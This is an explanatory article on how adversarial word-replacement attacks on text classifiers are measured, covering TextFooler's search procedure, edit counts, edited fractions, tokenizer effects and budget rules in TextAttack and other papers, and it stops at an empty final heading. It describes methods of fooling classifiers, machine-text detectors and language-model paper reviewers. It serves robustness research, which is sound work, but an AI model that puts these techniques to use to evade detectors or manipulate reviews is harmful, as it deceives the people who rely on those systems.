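# Attack budgets for adversarial text: counting edits or measuring the share of the text changed

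## How word-replacement attacks work and what a budget limits

An adversarial attack on text makes small changes to an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly, in search of a version that the model gets wrong. The changed input is an adversarial text, and the model under test is the attacked model, or "victim model" in many papers. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort texts under a few labels, such as positive or negative for film reviews and sport or business for news items. The usual change replaces one word with a near-synonym. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library of such attacks, gives an example in which replacing one word reversed a sentiment classifier's rating. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative. It was a version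 of BERT, a 2018 language model used in many of the field's early measurements.

Papers normally report how much text an attack changed. Some count the changed words, while others divide that count by the length of the text and report a percentage. The choice of measure can change which dataset appears easiest to attack, which model appears most robust and which attack appears to change the least text, so a reader needs to know which measure a paper uses and how the attack produced the reported number.

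### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Two measures describe how often an attack works, separately from how much it changes the text. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the same library, describes a run on 200 film-review sentences. The model already misclassified 43 of them without any changes, so the software skipped those and attacked the other 157. It found an adversarial version for 128 and failed on 29.

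Attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors: 128 of 157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has had its try: 29 of 200, or 14.5%. The two don't add up to 100%, because the 43 early mistakes count in the second denominator and not in the first. The model's original accuracy links them:

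accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here 78.5% × 18.5% gives 14.5%. If a worse model had classified only 100 of the 200 correctly and the attack had flipped 71 of those, accuracy under attack would again be 14.5%, even though the attack succeeded less often (71% of the time). A low accuracy under attack can come from a strong attack, a poor model or both.

### TextFooler, step by step

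Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla-language models, lists it among the standard baselines, and *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still compare their new attacks against it. TextFooler doesn't need access to the model's internals. With each query, it submits one text and gets back a label and a confidence score for each label.

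The attack begins by deleting each word in turn and resubmitting the shortened text. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the model's score for the correct label Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where X is the text and F_Y is the score for Y. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score, which pushes that word further up the ranking. TextFooler then sorts the words by importance and removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, since swapping those tends to wreck the grammar.

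TextFooler then tries to replace words one at a time, starting with the top-ranked word. It looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It discards candidates that belong to a different part of speech or that, according to a separate language encoder, change the meaning of the sentence too much. It then queries the model with each remaining candidate in place. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, if any lowers it, and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if the label hasn't changed by the end of the list.

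Suppose a model gives "The plot is thin but the acting shines" a positive score of 0.90, and anything below 0.50 counts as negative. Deleting "shines" lowers the score to 0.55, deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting any other word has less effect, so TextFooler starts with "shines". Replacing it with "glows" gives 0.70 and "gleams" gives 0.62. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "gleams", the lower-scoring option, and moves on to "acting". Replacing that with "performing" gives 0.45 and "playacting" gives 0.31, and both flip the label. If the encoder rates "performing" as closer in meaning, TextFooler chooses it, even though "playacting" lowers the score more. The attack then stops, having replaced two words.

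Perhaps "playacting" alone would have been enough, but TextFooler doesn't check. It ranks the words once, on the original text, settles each replacement before it looks at the next, and doesn't go back to restore words that turned out not to matter. Its final number of changes is therefore enough to succeed, but may not be the minimum. Liu and colleagues object to the ranking in particular, because deleting a word distorts its context and the text keeps changing while the attack works through the list. Their attack first changes more words than the final limit allows, then restores original words, choosing at each step the restoration that leaves the models it is working on least confident in the correct label.

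The ranking matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random instead, holding the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Two attacks can therefore change the same share of a text but differ greatly in strength.

### Edit count, text length and edited fraction

One word replaced by another is one edit. The edit count, k, is the number of edits that separate the adversarial text from the original. The text length, L, is the number of words in the original. Dividing one by the other gives the edited fraction:

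ρ = k / L

Jin and colleagues attacked a film-review sentence that describes characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", changing three of the sentence's 12 words, so k = 3, L = 12 and ρ = 25%. In another of their examples, "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". This attack changed fewer words (k = 2) but a larger share of the sentence (L = 6, ρ = 33%).

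The edited fraction goes by several names. Jin and colleagues call it the percentage of perturbed words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the perturbation rate and computes it by counting the positions where the old and new words differ, then dividing by L. This works as long as every edit replaces one word with one word, so that the text keeps its length.

### Why text needs a stated limit

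Research on adversarial examples took off with images, where a change can be too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled an image classifier by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which a person would not notice. A limit on pixel changes can therefore be low enough that any attack within it is invisible to people and leaves the image's content unchanged.

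Replacing a word is never an imperceptible change. A reader comparing two versions of a text will notice that "perfect" has become "spotless". As Morris, Lifland and colleagues wrote in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), the idea of an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text". Attacks therefore need some other limit on how much they rewrite, because enough replacements can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a model that then answers "negative" is correct.

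Many researchers therefore cap the number or share of words that an attack may replace, usually alongside checks on meaning and grammar. The cap is only a proxy for keeping the correct answer unchanged, and it can fail after a single replacement. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a kid in a red hat who is running, so "a kid is running" follows from it. Replacing "kid" with "girl" produces a statement that no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right to do so.

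### What "budget" refers to

An edit limit is the most that an attack may change, fixed before it runs as either a count or a fraction. A realised edit size is how much the attack changed a particular text, which researchers measure afterwards. TextFooler has similarity checks that restrain it but no edit limit, so the percentages that Jin and colleagues report are realised sizes. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogued for *TextAttack*, three cap the number of changed words, three cap the percentage and one caps a distance in characters. The other nine, including TextFooler, have none of these caps.

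Confusing the average share of words changed with a limit on that share leads to bad comparisons. An attack that has no limit, succeeds on most texts and changes 6% of the words on average might not do as well under a 6% limit. Some texts may have needed 2% and others 15%, and under the limit the attack would fail on every text that needed more than 6%, unless the search could find a smaller edit that also worked.

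The literature uses "budget" for both quantities and also for the query limit, which is the most times an attack may call the model while it searches. Liu and colleagues use the word in three ways in one paper: a budget of 0.15 for the share of the text that the finished adversarial version may change, a "perturbation budget" of 0.2 that the search may reach before it starts restoring words, and a query budget of 10 or 100 calls, depending on the type of attack. Liang and colleagues set a query budget and a "Pert budget" for the edited fraction, and they link the two through a cap that can tighten as fewer queries remain. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests software for detecting machine-written text, uses "budget" for a distance measured after an editing attack has finished, so the word there means the size of the actual change rather than the amount allowed.

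Guo and colleagues use "budget" to mean only the number of queries to the model. They allow between 50 and 1,000 queries per text, with higher limits for datasets with longer texts, and report the share of words changed as a result. The query limit doesn't cap edits, but it does affect how many are made. Their attack, LBA, receives only the model's label, not its scores. It starts from a randomly altered text that the model already misclassifies and uses the remaining queries to look for a better version, judged partly by how few words it changes. Against BERT on film-review sentences, LBA changed an average of 14.03% of the words with 50 queries per text and 12.05% with 150. Comparing the edit sizes of two such attacks therefore requires knowing their query limits.

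### The datasets that recur

Studies of these attacks often use the same small group of English datasets. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues print the same figures for MR, AG News, Yelp and IMDB, the four they still use in 2026.

| Dataset | What the attack changes | What the model decides | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A short statement paired with an image caption | Whether the statement follows from the caption, contradicts it or does neither | 8 |
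| MR | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | 20 |
| AG News | The title and description of a news item | Which of four topics it belongs to | 43 |
| Yelp | A customer review | Positive or negative | 152 |
| IMDB | A whole film review | Positive or negative | 215 |
| Fake News | The title and body of a news article | Genuine or fake | 885 |

The figure for SNLI looks low for a dataset of sentence pairs because the attack may change only one sentence of each pair. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) state this rule in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* and report an average length of 9 words for that sentence. Liang and colleagues report 20 for SNLI, perhaps because they count both sentences, 18 for MR and 133 for Yelp.

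How researchers prepare the texts can also change the percentage, so a dataset's name alone isn't enough to determine the length L. Alzantot and colleagues used IMDB reviews that averaged 229 words but limited them to 100 words for their experiments. For a review of average length, that limit more than doubles the percentage that any given number of edits represents.

The gap between datasets is much larger than any of these differences. Swapping three words always counts as three edits, but it changes 37.5% of an 8-word SNLI sentence and 1.4% of a 215-word IMDB review.

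## Deciding what counts as one edit and what to divide by

Calculating ρ = k / L requires specifying the units and how to compare the two texts. For example, replacing "thin" with "insubstantial" in the eight-word sentence "The plot is thin but the acting shines" is one edit if the units are words separated by spaces. Language models process tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words (subwords), and a long, rare word usually becomes several tokens. If a model's tokenizer keeps every word of the original whole but splits "insubstantial" into "in", "sub" and "stantial", the replacement turns one token into three. It also turns four characters into 13.

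Two measures are common. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

| Unit | Original length | Altered length | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance | Levenshtein ÷ original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
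| Subword tokens | 8 | 10 | undefined | 3 | 37.5% |
| Characters, with spaces | 38 | 47 | undefined | 11 | 28.9% |

The token distance is 3 because the change replaces "thin" with "in" and adds two more tokens. For characters, the best alignment keeps the "t" and "i" of "thin", and each of the other 11 letters of "insubstantial" takes one edit. So the same change is 12.5% of the sentence in words, 28.9% in characters and 37.5% in tokens.

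### Why Hamming distance fails after an insertion

The perturbation rate that Liang and colleagues compute is a Hamming distance in words divided by L. Suppose one word is added to "The plot is thin but the acting shines" to make "The main plot is thin but the acting shines". The altered text has nine words and the original has eight, so the distance is strictly undefined, because Hamming distance requires texts of equal length. Padding the end of the original with a blank makes the distance computable, but the result isn't useful. "Plot" is now compared with "main", "is" with "plot", and so on, which produces eight mismatches. Dividing by the original length gives an edited fraction of 100% for one added word.

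Levenshtein distance avoids this by looking for the best alignment. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the original into the first j words of the altered text. Then

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't. The three options are deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The grid below applies the rule to the start of the example, with the original running down the side.

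| | (nothing) | The | main | plot | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **plot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **is** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 1. The remaining words match, so the distance for the whole sentence is also 1.

The difference also matters outside attack statistics. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark for machine-written text that hides a pattern with one bit per token. Software reads the pattern back by finding the closest match in a stored list. On intact 200-token texts, searching by Hamming distance and by Levenshtein distance both recovered the right pattern more than 99% of the time. The Hamming version was brittle under attacks that altered about 10% of the tokens, because one insertion or deletion misaligns every bit after it. The Levenshtein version still recovered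 nearly 60% of the watermarks after word insertion, which was among the harder attacks for it.

### Whose tokens, and which edits

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that deals with most of these problems. An edit deletes, inserts or substitutes a single token, which is a contiguous chunk of characters such as a word or part of one. The distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, using only the kinds of edit the attacker can make. If the attacker can only substitute, this is the Hamming distance. If the attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, replacing "thin" with "insubstantial" takes two edits. The permitted edits also matter for defences, since a guarantee that covers only substitutions no longer holds once an attacker inserts a word.

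The tokenizer in this definition sets the units for counting the attacker's edits, and it can differ from the model's own. Huang and colleagues split text at spaces for their counts, although their classifier is built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that takes subwords as input. Splitting at spaces keeps their counts in line with earlier work on word replacement and lets two models with different tokenizers be tested against the same attack under the same count. If each model's own tokens were the unit, replacing "thin" might count as three edits against one model and two against another.

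Some studies set the limit in one unit and make edits in another. The attacks in *Look It Up* are limited to 10% of the model's tokens, or 20 tokens in a 200-token text, but they edit whole words. The deletion attack removes random words until their tokens add up to the limit. The synonym attack counts the tokens of the words it removes but not those of the words it inserts, so swapping "thin" for "insubstantial" counts as one token, although the token-level Levenshtein distance is 3. Attacks with the same 10% limit can therefore produce texts at quite different token-level distances from the originals.

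Token counts can also differ greatly from the amount of change a reader sees. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) measured the attacks in RAID, a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, by dividing the Levenshtein distance in tokens of the Falcon language model by the length of the longer text. The median was 18% for replacing words with synonyms, 61% for paraphrasing, 96% for swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, and 98% for inserting zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the page. The last two attacks leave the text looking almost the same but change nearly every token because of how the tokenizer handles unusual characters.

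Smaller conventions also affect the result. Changing only capitals gave a median of 4% in the same measurements, but would give zero if the software lowercased both texts before comparing them. A tokenizer that separates punctuation from words produces more tokens, so the same number of replaced words is a smaller fraction of the text.

Edits should be counted by comparing the finished text with the original, not by adding up the attack's steps. Guo and colleagues' attack can return to a position it has already changed and try another synonym. Five replacements at one position still leave one changed word, or none if the attack ends by restoring the original. Many attacks avoid the issue by changing each word at most once, a restriction that *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes as widely used.

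### Original length, altered length or something between

When an attack adds or removes words, the original and altered texts differ in length, so the share of the text changed depends on which length is the denominator. *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (Raina and Gales, 2022) counts replacing N words as N edits, and does the same for appending N words to the end. The first two rows below show these two cases with N = 5.

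| Change to a 20-word text | Edits | ÷ original length | ÷ altered length | ÷ longer length | ÷ mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 5 words | 5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Append 5 words | 5 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Delete 5 words | 5 | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 28.6% |
| Append 30 words | 30 | 150% | 60% | 60% | 85.7% |

The original length is known before the attack starts and is the same for every attack on that text, but the fraction can pass 100%, which may be a drawback. Dividing by the longer length, as Li and colleagues do, prevents that, because a Levenshtein distance is never greater than the length of the longer text. This is convenient for their purpose, which is sorting texts into bands. But it gives large additions similar values. Appending 100 words to a 20-word text gives 83%, and appending 200 gives 91%. With the original length, the figures are 500% and 1,000%,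 so the second addition still measures twice the first. The altered length is the least attractive choice, since the attack determines the denominator and heavy deletion can send the fraction above 100%.

### Which words belong in the denominator

Many attacks can change only some of the words in a text. Roth and colleagues describe attacks that leave stop words unchanged, attacks that replace only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and an attack on sentiment classifiers that leaves negations and any word it identifies as expressing sentiment unchanged. The denominator can include all words or only those the attack may replace.

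In "The plot is thin but the acting shines", a typical stop-word list covers "the" (twice), "is" and "but", leaving four replaceable words. Replacing "thin" changes 12.5% of all words but 25% of the replaceable ones. The first percentage measures how much of the text a reader sees changed, and the second measures how much of the text open to the attack has been changed. When the denominator is all words, this attack reaches at most 50%, which means it has replaced every word it could.

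Which words count as replaceable also depends on the attack, because stop-word lists differ and one attack may find no suitable synonym for a word that another can replace. Two attacks that change the same single word can therefore report different fractions if they divide by the number of replaceable words. The total number of words in the original is a safer denominator for comparing attacks, though the number of replaceable words is worth reporting too.

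Entailment datasets such as SNLI raise a similar choice, because attacks usually change only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, and not the premise. The two words that TextFooler replaced in "The child is at the beach" were 33% of the hypothesis. Including a 14-word premise in the denominator lowers the figure to 10%, and even replacing the entire hypothesis would give only 30%. If the published average lengths for SNLI, 8 and 20 words, reflect these two conventions, a reader who misses the difference will think one attack changed 2.5 times as large a share of the text as another that changed the same number of words.

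A model may not process all of a long text. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested scored at most 512 tokens. Only 5.2% of the unaltered machine-written texts exceeded that limit, but 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces did, because the extra characters break words into many more tokens. In the same share of the texts with zero-width spaces, the edit distance was greater for the whole text than for the part that the detector scored. Edits beyond the limit can't directly affect the model's output, although a person reading the text would still come across them.

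### When an attack adds or rewrites text

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, studied attacks on language models that review scientific papers. The attacks altered a paper's text to raise the scores that models such as GPT-4o gave it. Lin and colleagues measured edit size in characters, using only the sentences that had changed:

modification rate = changed characters / mean length of the original and altered sentences

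| Attack | What it changes | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | Adds punctuation inside words | 0.7% |
| DeepWordBug | Adds typing errors | 0.9% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 7.6% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words, using a language model's suggestions | 13.6% |
| StyleAdv | Rewrites sentences in another style, here that of the Bible | 131% |

They also show how each attack altered one sentence of 20 words and 139 characters. TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", and BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". Each attack changed one word in 20, or 5%. Counted in characters, the first change takes 7 edits and the second takes 2, so the formula above gives rates of 5.0% and 1.4%. The second change has the lower rate even though it reverses the word's meaning. Character counts measure differences in spelling, so they work well for typing errors but poorly for synonyms.

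StyleAdv's version of the sentence inserts "a variety of" and "the", and turns "one-shot" into "one shot". Splitting one word into two takes a substitution and an insertion, so the total is 6 word edits, or 30% of the original length. In characters, the total is 18 edits, a modification rate of 12.2%, which is far below the average of 131%.

Other sentences surely changed more, which would explain part of the figure, but an average of 131% is still hard to reach with Levenshtein distance. The distance can't exceed the length of the longer sentence, so even if the two sentences in each pair had nothing in common, the longer one would have to be, on average, at least 1.9 times as long as the shorter one. The definition lists insertions, deletions and substitutions without requiring the smallest possible number of them, so the software may have counted each replaced character as a deletion plus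 an insertion. A complete rewrite at the same length would then score 200%. Whatever the reason, the figure doesn't mean that the attack changed 131% of the text, and it shouldn't be compared with a word-based percentage.

Leaving out unchanged sentences also means the rate measures how heavily the attack edited the sentences it touched, rather than how much of the paper it changed. In a paper of 200 sentences, each 139 characters long, adding one punctuation mark to a single sentence gives a modification rate of 0.7%, and so does adding one to each of 50 sentences. Measured against the whole paper, ignoring the spaces between sentences, the first attack changes 0.004% of the characters and the second changes 0.18%.

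Much larger edits raised the success rate only slightly. On one of the two datasets, StyleAdv succeeded on 82% to 92% of papers, depending on the model, and PuncAttack on 77% to 87%. However, the threshold for success was low, since an attack only had to raise the sum of eight scores by at least one point. A stricter threshold might have shown a larger difference between the attacks.

Another option is to report added text separately. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that edit a document to raise its rank in search results. For each attack, it gives the average number of inserted tokens and the average token-level Levenshtein distance, both as plain counts. The figures below are for documents that started between ranks 51 and 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset.

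| Attack | What it changes | Inserted tokens | Levenshtein distance (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Replaces words | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| IDEM | Adds a sentence | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| CRAFT (Llama version) | Adds text written by a fine-tuned language model | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| AttChain | Rewrites passages step by step | 22.4 | 38.8 |

Equal numbers in the two columns mean that the attack only inserted text, as IDEM and CRAFT did. For AttChain, about 16 of the 39 edits are replacements or deletions. The columns rank PRADA and IDEM in opposite orders because PRADA inserts almost nothing but has a greater total distance. Someone worried about lost content would prefer IDEM, which deletes none, while someone worried about conspicuous new sentences might prefer PRADA. A reader needs both columns to see this trade-off. Bigdeli and colleagues describe PRADA as "insertion-heavy" in their discussion, although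 their own figure for its insertions is 0.1.

Having both counts helps catch errors. If an attack only inserts tokens, each one adds at least one to the distance, so the number of inserted tokens can't exceed the distance. For the lowest-ranked documents on the same dataset, the study reports 11.2 inserted tokens and a distance of 6.3 for PAT, an attack that adds a short string of trigger words. On two other datasets, PAT's two counts match, at between 6.3 and 6.5, so the 11.2 is probably a misprint.

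### The minimum definition

Roth and colleagues found little consistency between papers in the attackers and constraints they assume, so readers can't rely on convention to fill in a missing definition. For an edit count, a paper has to state the unit and the tokenizer that produces it, which kinds of edit it counts and how much weight each gets, and which part of the input it compares. For an edited fraction, it also has to state which text's length it divides by and which words that length excludes. The definition should also include any change to capitals or punctuation before counting.

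A paper on a word-replacement attack on SNLI could define both measures in two sentences: "Edit count is the Levenshtein distance between the original and final hypotheses, measured in words separated by spaces, with capitals and punctuation kept and each insertion, deletion or substitution counted as one edit. Edited fraction is that count divided by the number of words in the original hypothesis, including stop words."

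## Setting the limit: a number, a percentage or both

The simplest edit limit is a fixed number of words. The attack counts the words it replaces and stops at, say, 20. If the limit is a percentage, the software first has to multiply it by the length of each text to get a number of words. At 10%, the limit is two edits for a 20-word sentence and 20 for a 200-word review. Researchers also have to decide how to round the result, when to apply the limit and how many queries to allow. Any of these choices can change the success rate.

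### Applying a limit before, during or after the search

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies its edit limit before trying any replacements. The attack ranks the words as TextFooler does, shortlists a fixed share from the top of the ranking and leaves the rest of the text alone. As a result, it can make fewer edits than the limit permits. If the limit is two edits in a 20-word sentence and one of the two shortlisted words has no usable synonym, the attack can make only one edit. An attack that counts edits during the search can skip that word and edit the next one in the ranking instead.

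Other researchers check the size of the change after the attack ends. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to up to 20% of the words in a film review and 25% in an SNLI sentence, and counted any attack that exceeded the limit as a failure. In *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2023) counted an adversarial text only if fewer than 25% of its tokens were modified and its similarity score with the original was above 0.5.

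TextFooler has the same success rate whether it stops at the limit or its over-limit results are discarded afterwards. It never restores a word, so its edit count only goes up, and the limit doesn't affect which words it picks. If it needs three edits to flip the label, it fails a two-edit limit either way, and stopping early only saves queries.

When the limit is checked can matter for attacks that revise their earlier edits. The genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 altered versions of a text and combines pairs of them to make new ones. Each new version takes every word at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then tries to replace one more word. A new version can have fewer edits than either parent, so a version over the limit may still lead to one within it. TextAttack's implementation treats the percentage as a constraint, so it filters candidates throughout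 the search. The two implementations could therefore have different success rates under the same nominal limit.

The attack by Ni and colleagues inserts, removes and replaces words at random, then picks the successful version with the fewest modifications. That choice should reduce the number of successes rejected by a final check on modification and similarity limits. With replacements switched off, the attack succeeded on 69% of AG News items against one classifier, compared with 93% for the recommended mix of edits. Ni and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to the limits, which still ruled out some altered texts that could fool the model.

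### The settings in use

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) caps its attack at 20 replaced words per text on all four of its datasets, whose average lengths range from 44 to 292 words. The geometry-based attack picks replacements that push the model's internal representation of the text in the direction that most increases the model's error.

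The table below shows how many edits each limit would allow on texts of three lengths, which are the averages Jin and colleagues gave for SNLI, AG News and IMDB. The counts are rounded down so that no text exceeds its limit.

| Limit | 8-word SNLI sentence | 43-word AG News item | 215-word IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | all 8 words | 20 words (47%) | 20 words (9%) |
| At most 20% | 1 word | 8 words | 43 words |
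| At most 25% | 2 words | 10 words | 53 words |
| Under 25% | 1 word | 10 words | 53 words |

A limit of 20 words doesn't restrict an attack on a typical SNLI sentence, which is shorter than that. Going by the average lengths that Meng and colleagues report for their own data, the same limit allows changes to 45% of an AG News item and 7% of an IMDB review. A percentage limit, by contrast, can allow too many edits in long texts: 25% of a long review is 53 words, which is more than an average news item contains. The last two rows differ only for the SNLI sentence, where two edits come to exactly 25%, so "at most 25%" allows both edits and "under 25%" allows only one.

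Alzantot and colleagues cut their film reviews to 100 words, so their 20% limit allowed at most 20 edits, the same number that Meng and colleagues chose. In Alzantot and colleagues' successful attacks, an average of 14.7% of the words changed in reviews and 23% in SNLI sentences. The SNLI average is very close to the 25% limit for those sentences, which allows two edits (22%) in a nine-word sentence. Alzantot and colleagues say a higher limit would have raised the success rate and lowered the quality of the texts. Volunteers rated 100 adversarial reviews, and 92.3% of their ratings matched the original label, which is some evidence that the 20% limit was low enough for reviews.

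Jin and colleagues' headline result is accuracy below 10% with less than 20% of the words changed, but TextFooler has no edit limit, so it didn't have to stop at 20%. Studies that use TextFooler don't always make clear whether they added a limit. Meng and colleagues ran it alongside their own attack and two others, PWWS and BAE-R, and write that all four stop at a maximum number of replaced words, but they give that number only for their own attack. They ran the other three with TextAttack's default settings, and its documentation lists no cap on changed words for TextFooler, PWWS or BAE. Their comparisons between models are still sound because they kept each attack's settings the same for every model. Comparisons between attacks are less reliable because three of the four may have had no limit.

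Percentage limits seem to have become more common in the library over time. The documentation now covers 24 attacks, including two with word limits that are newer than the 2020 catalogue, A2T (2021) and LEAP (2023), and both limit the percentage of words changed. The documentation advises against comparing attacks with their default settings, since a higher success rate might only reflect looser constraints.

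### How a defence benchmark arrived at 30% and 10%

Most of these limits rest on the researchers' judgement. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to choose theirs by experiment (this is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied text detectors). They were comparing 11 ways of defending a BERT classifier and wanted every defence to face the same attack settings, so they set a minimum similarity score and maximums for synonyms per word, the fraction of words edited and the number of queries. They limited the fraction because most attacks had no such limit and sometimes changed every word in a sentence, which was too difficult for defences to resist.

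To choose the values, they ran five attacks against undefended BERT, varied one setting at a time and measured how far accuracy under attack fell. Allowing more than about 50 synonyms per word reduced accuracy very little further, so they chose 50. They used the same procedure to set the edited fraction at 0.3 for AG News and 0.1 for IMDB. They considered the gap reasonable because their IMDB reviews averaged 208 words and their AG News items 44.

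For texts of average length, these limits allow:

AG News: 0.3 × 44 = 13.2, or about 13 words

IMDB: 0.1 × 208 = 20.8, or about 21 words

The two datasets differ in both the percentage and the number of edits allowed. An average IMDB review is 4.7 times as long as an AG News item and is allowed 1.6 times as many edits. A 30% limit on both datasets would have allowed 62 edits in the review, while a 13-edit limit would have allowed changes to about 6% of it.

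At most, the limits equalise the point at which further edits stop helping much. That point depends on the attacks and on the model, which was undefended BERT. A defended model may take more edits to fool, so a limit that hardly restrains an attack on the undefended model could stop an attack on the defended one partway through. The measured benefit of a defence would then depend partly on the limit chosen.

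Setting a separate percentage for each dataset also treats texts of the same length differently. An attack may change 30 words in a 100-word news item but only 10 in a 100-word film review. The percentages adjust for differences in length between datasets but not within them, so an attack may still make twice as many edits to an 88-word news item as to a 44-word one.

### TextAttack's rule, line by line

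TextAttack has a ready-made rule that uses both a percentage and a number:

maximum edits = max(⌈L × rate⌉, minimum)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". The user sets the rate, between 0 and 1, and can also set the minimum, which defaults to 1. The software goes through four steps before proposing each change. The figures in brackets are for an 11-word text with a rate of 0.1.

1. Multiply the number of words in the current text by the rate (1.1).
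2. Round the result up to a whole number (2).
3. Compare this with the minimum and keep the larger (2 if the minimum is 1, or 4 if it is 4).
4. Count the positions changed so far. If there are fewer than the maximum, this rule leaves every position open to change. Once the count reaches the maximum, it closes them all, so the attack can't even swap an earlier replacement for a better one.

According to the notes in the code, the minimum exists because a percentage might not make sense for very short texts. Their example is a 20-word text with a rate of 0.1 and a minimum of 4. The percentage alone would allow two edits, but the minimum raises the limit to four, or 20% of the text. With those settings, the minimum raises the limit for every text of 30 words or fewer.

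The default minimum of 1 has an effect only when the rate is zero, because rounding up already gives at least one edit for any higher rate. At a rate of zero, a user who expects no edits still gets one.

Rounding has a larger effect. The next table compares a 10% limit rounded up, as in TextAttack, with the same limit under the strict rule k ≤ ρL, which keeps the edited fraction at or below 10%.

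| Text length (words) | 10% of the length | Edits when rounding up | Edits under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 (25%) | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 (12.5%) | 0 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 2 (18.2%) | 1 (9.1%) |
| 20 | 2 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| 215 | 21.5 | 22 (10.2%) | 21 (9.8%) |

Under a 10% limit, an 8-word text gets one edit if the researcher rounds up and none if they round down. Rounding down means that no attack can change a text of fewer than ten words, so the researcher has to drop such texts or record them as failed attacks. For SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, Liang and colleagues sampled only sentences of more than 10 tokens, because shorter ones were unsuitable for attack within their edit limit. Rounding up keeps short texts in the test but lets the attack exceed the stated percentage. One edit to a four-word text, for example, changes 25% of it. The choice hardly matters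 for a 215-word review, but a paper that reports a "10% limit" on short sentences should state the rounding rule.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also raise the limit by one edit. In Python, the language TextAttack uses, 100 × 0.07 comes out as 7.000000000000001, so a limit of 7% of 100 words, rounded up, allows 8 edits instead of 7.

The formula uses the length of the current text, so the limit can grow when an attack inserts words. It stays the same when every edit replaces one word with one word. For example, a 20-word text with a rate of 0.1 starts with a maximum of two edits. After one insertion it has 21 words, and 10% of 21 rounds up to 3. If the software counts each inserted word as one changed position, the attack can make three insertions, or 15% of the original length. Using the original length in the formula would keep the limit fixed.

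TextAttack's rule takes the larger of a percentage and a number, which helps with short texts but does nothing to restrain attacks on long ones. Taking the smaller of the two restrains attacks on long texts but doesn't help with short ones. Suppose the limit is 25% of the words, up to a maximum of 20. The percentage applies to texts shorter than 80 words and the count to longer ones. An attack could change 10 words in an average AG News item, as before, and 20 instead of 53 in an average IMDB review. TextAttack users can set this kind of limit by applying two constraints at once, since a candidate has to satisfy both. One example command in the library's documentation combines a maximum edit distance of 12 with a 75% cap on the share of words changed.

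### How query limits interact with edit limits

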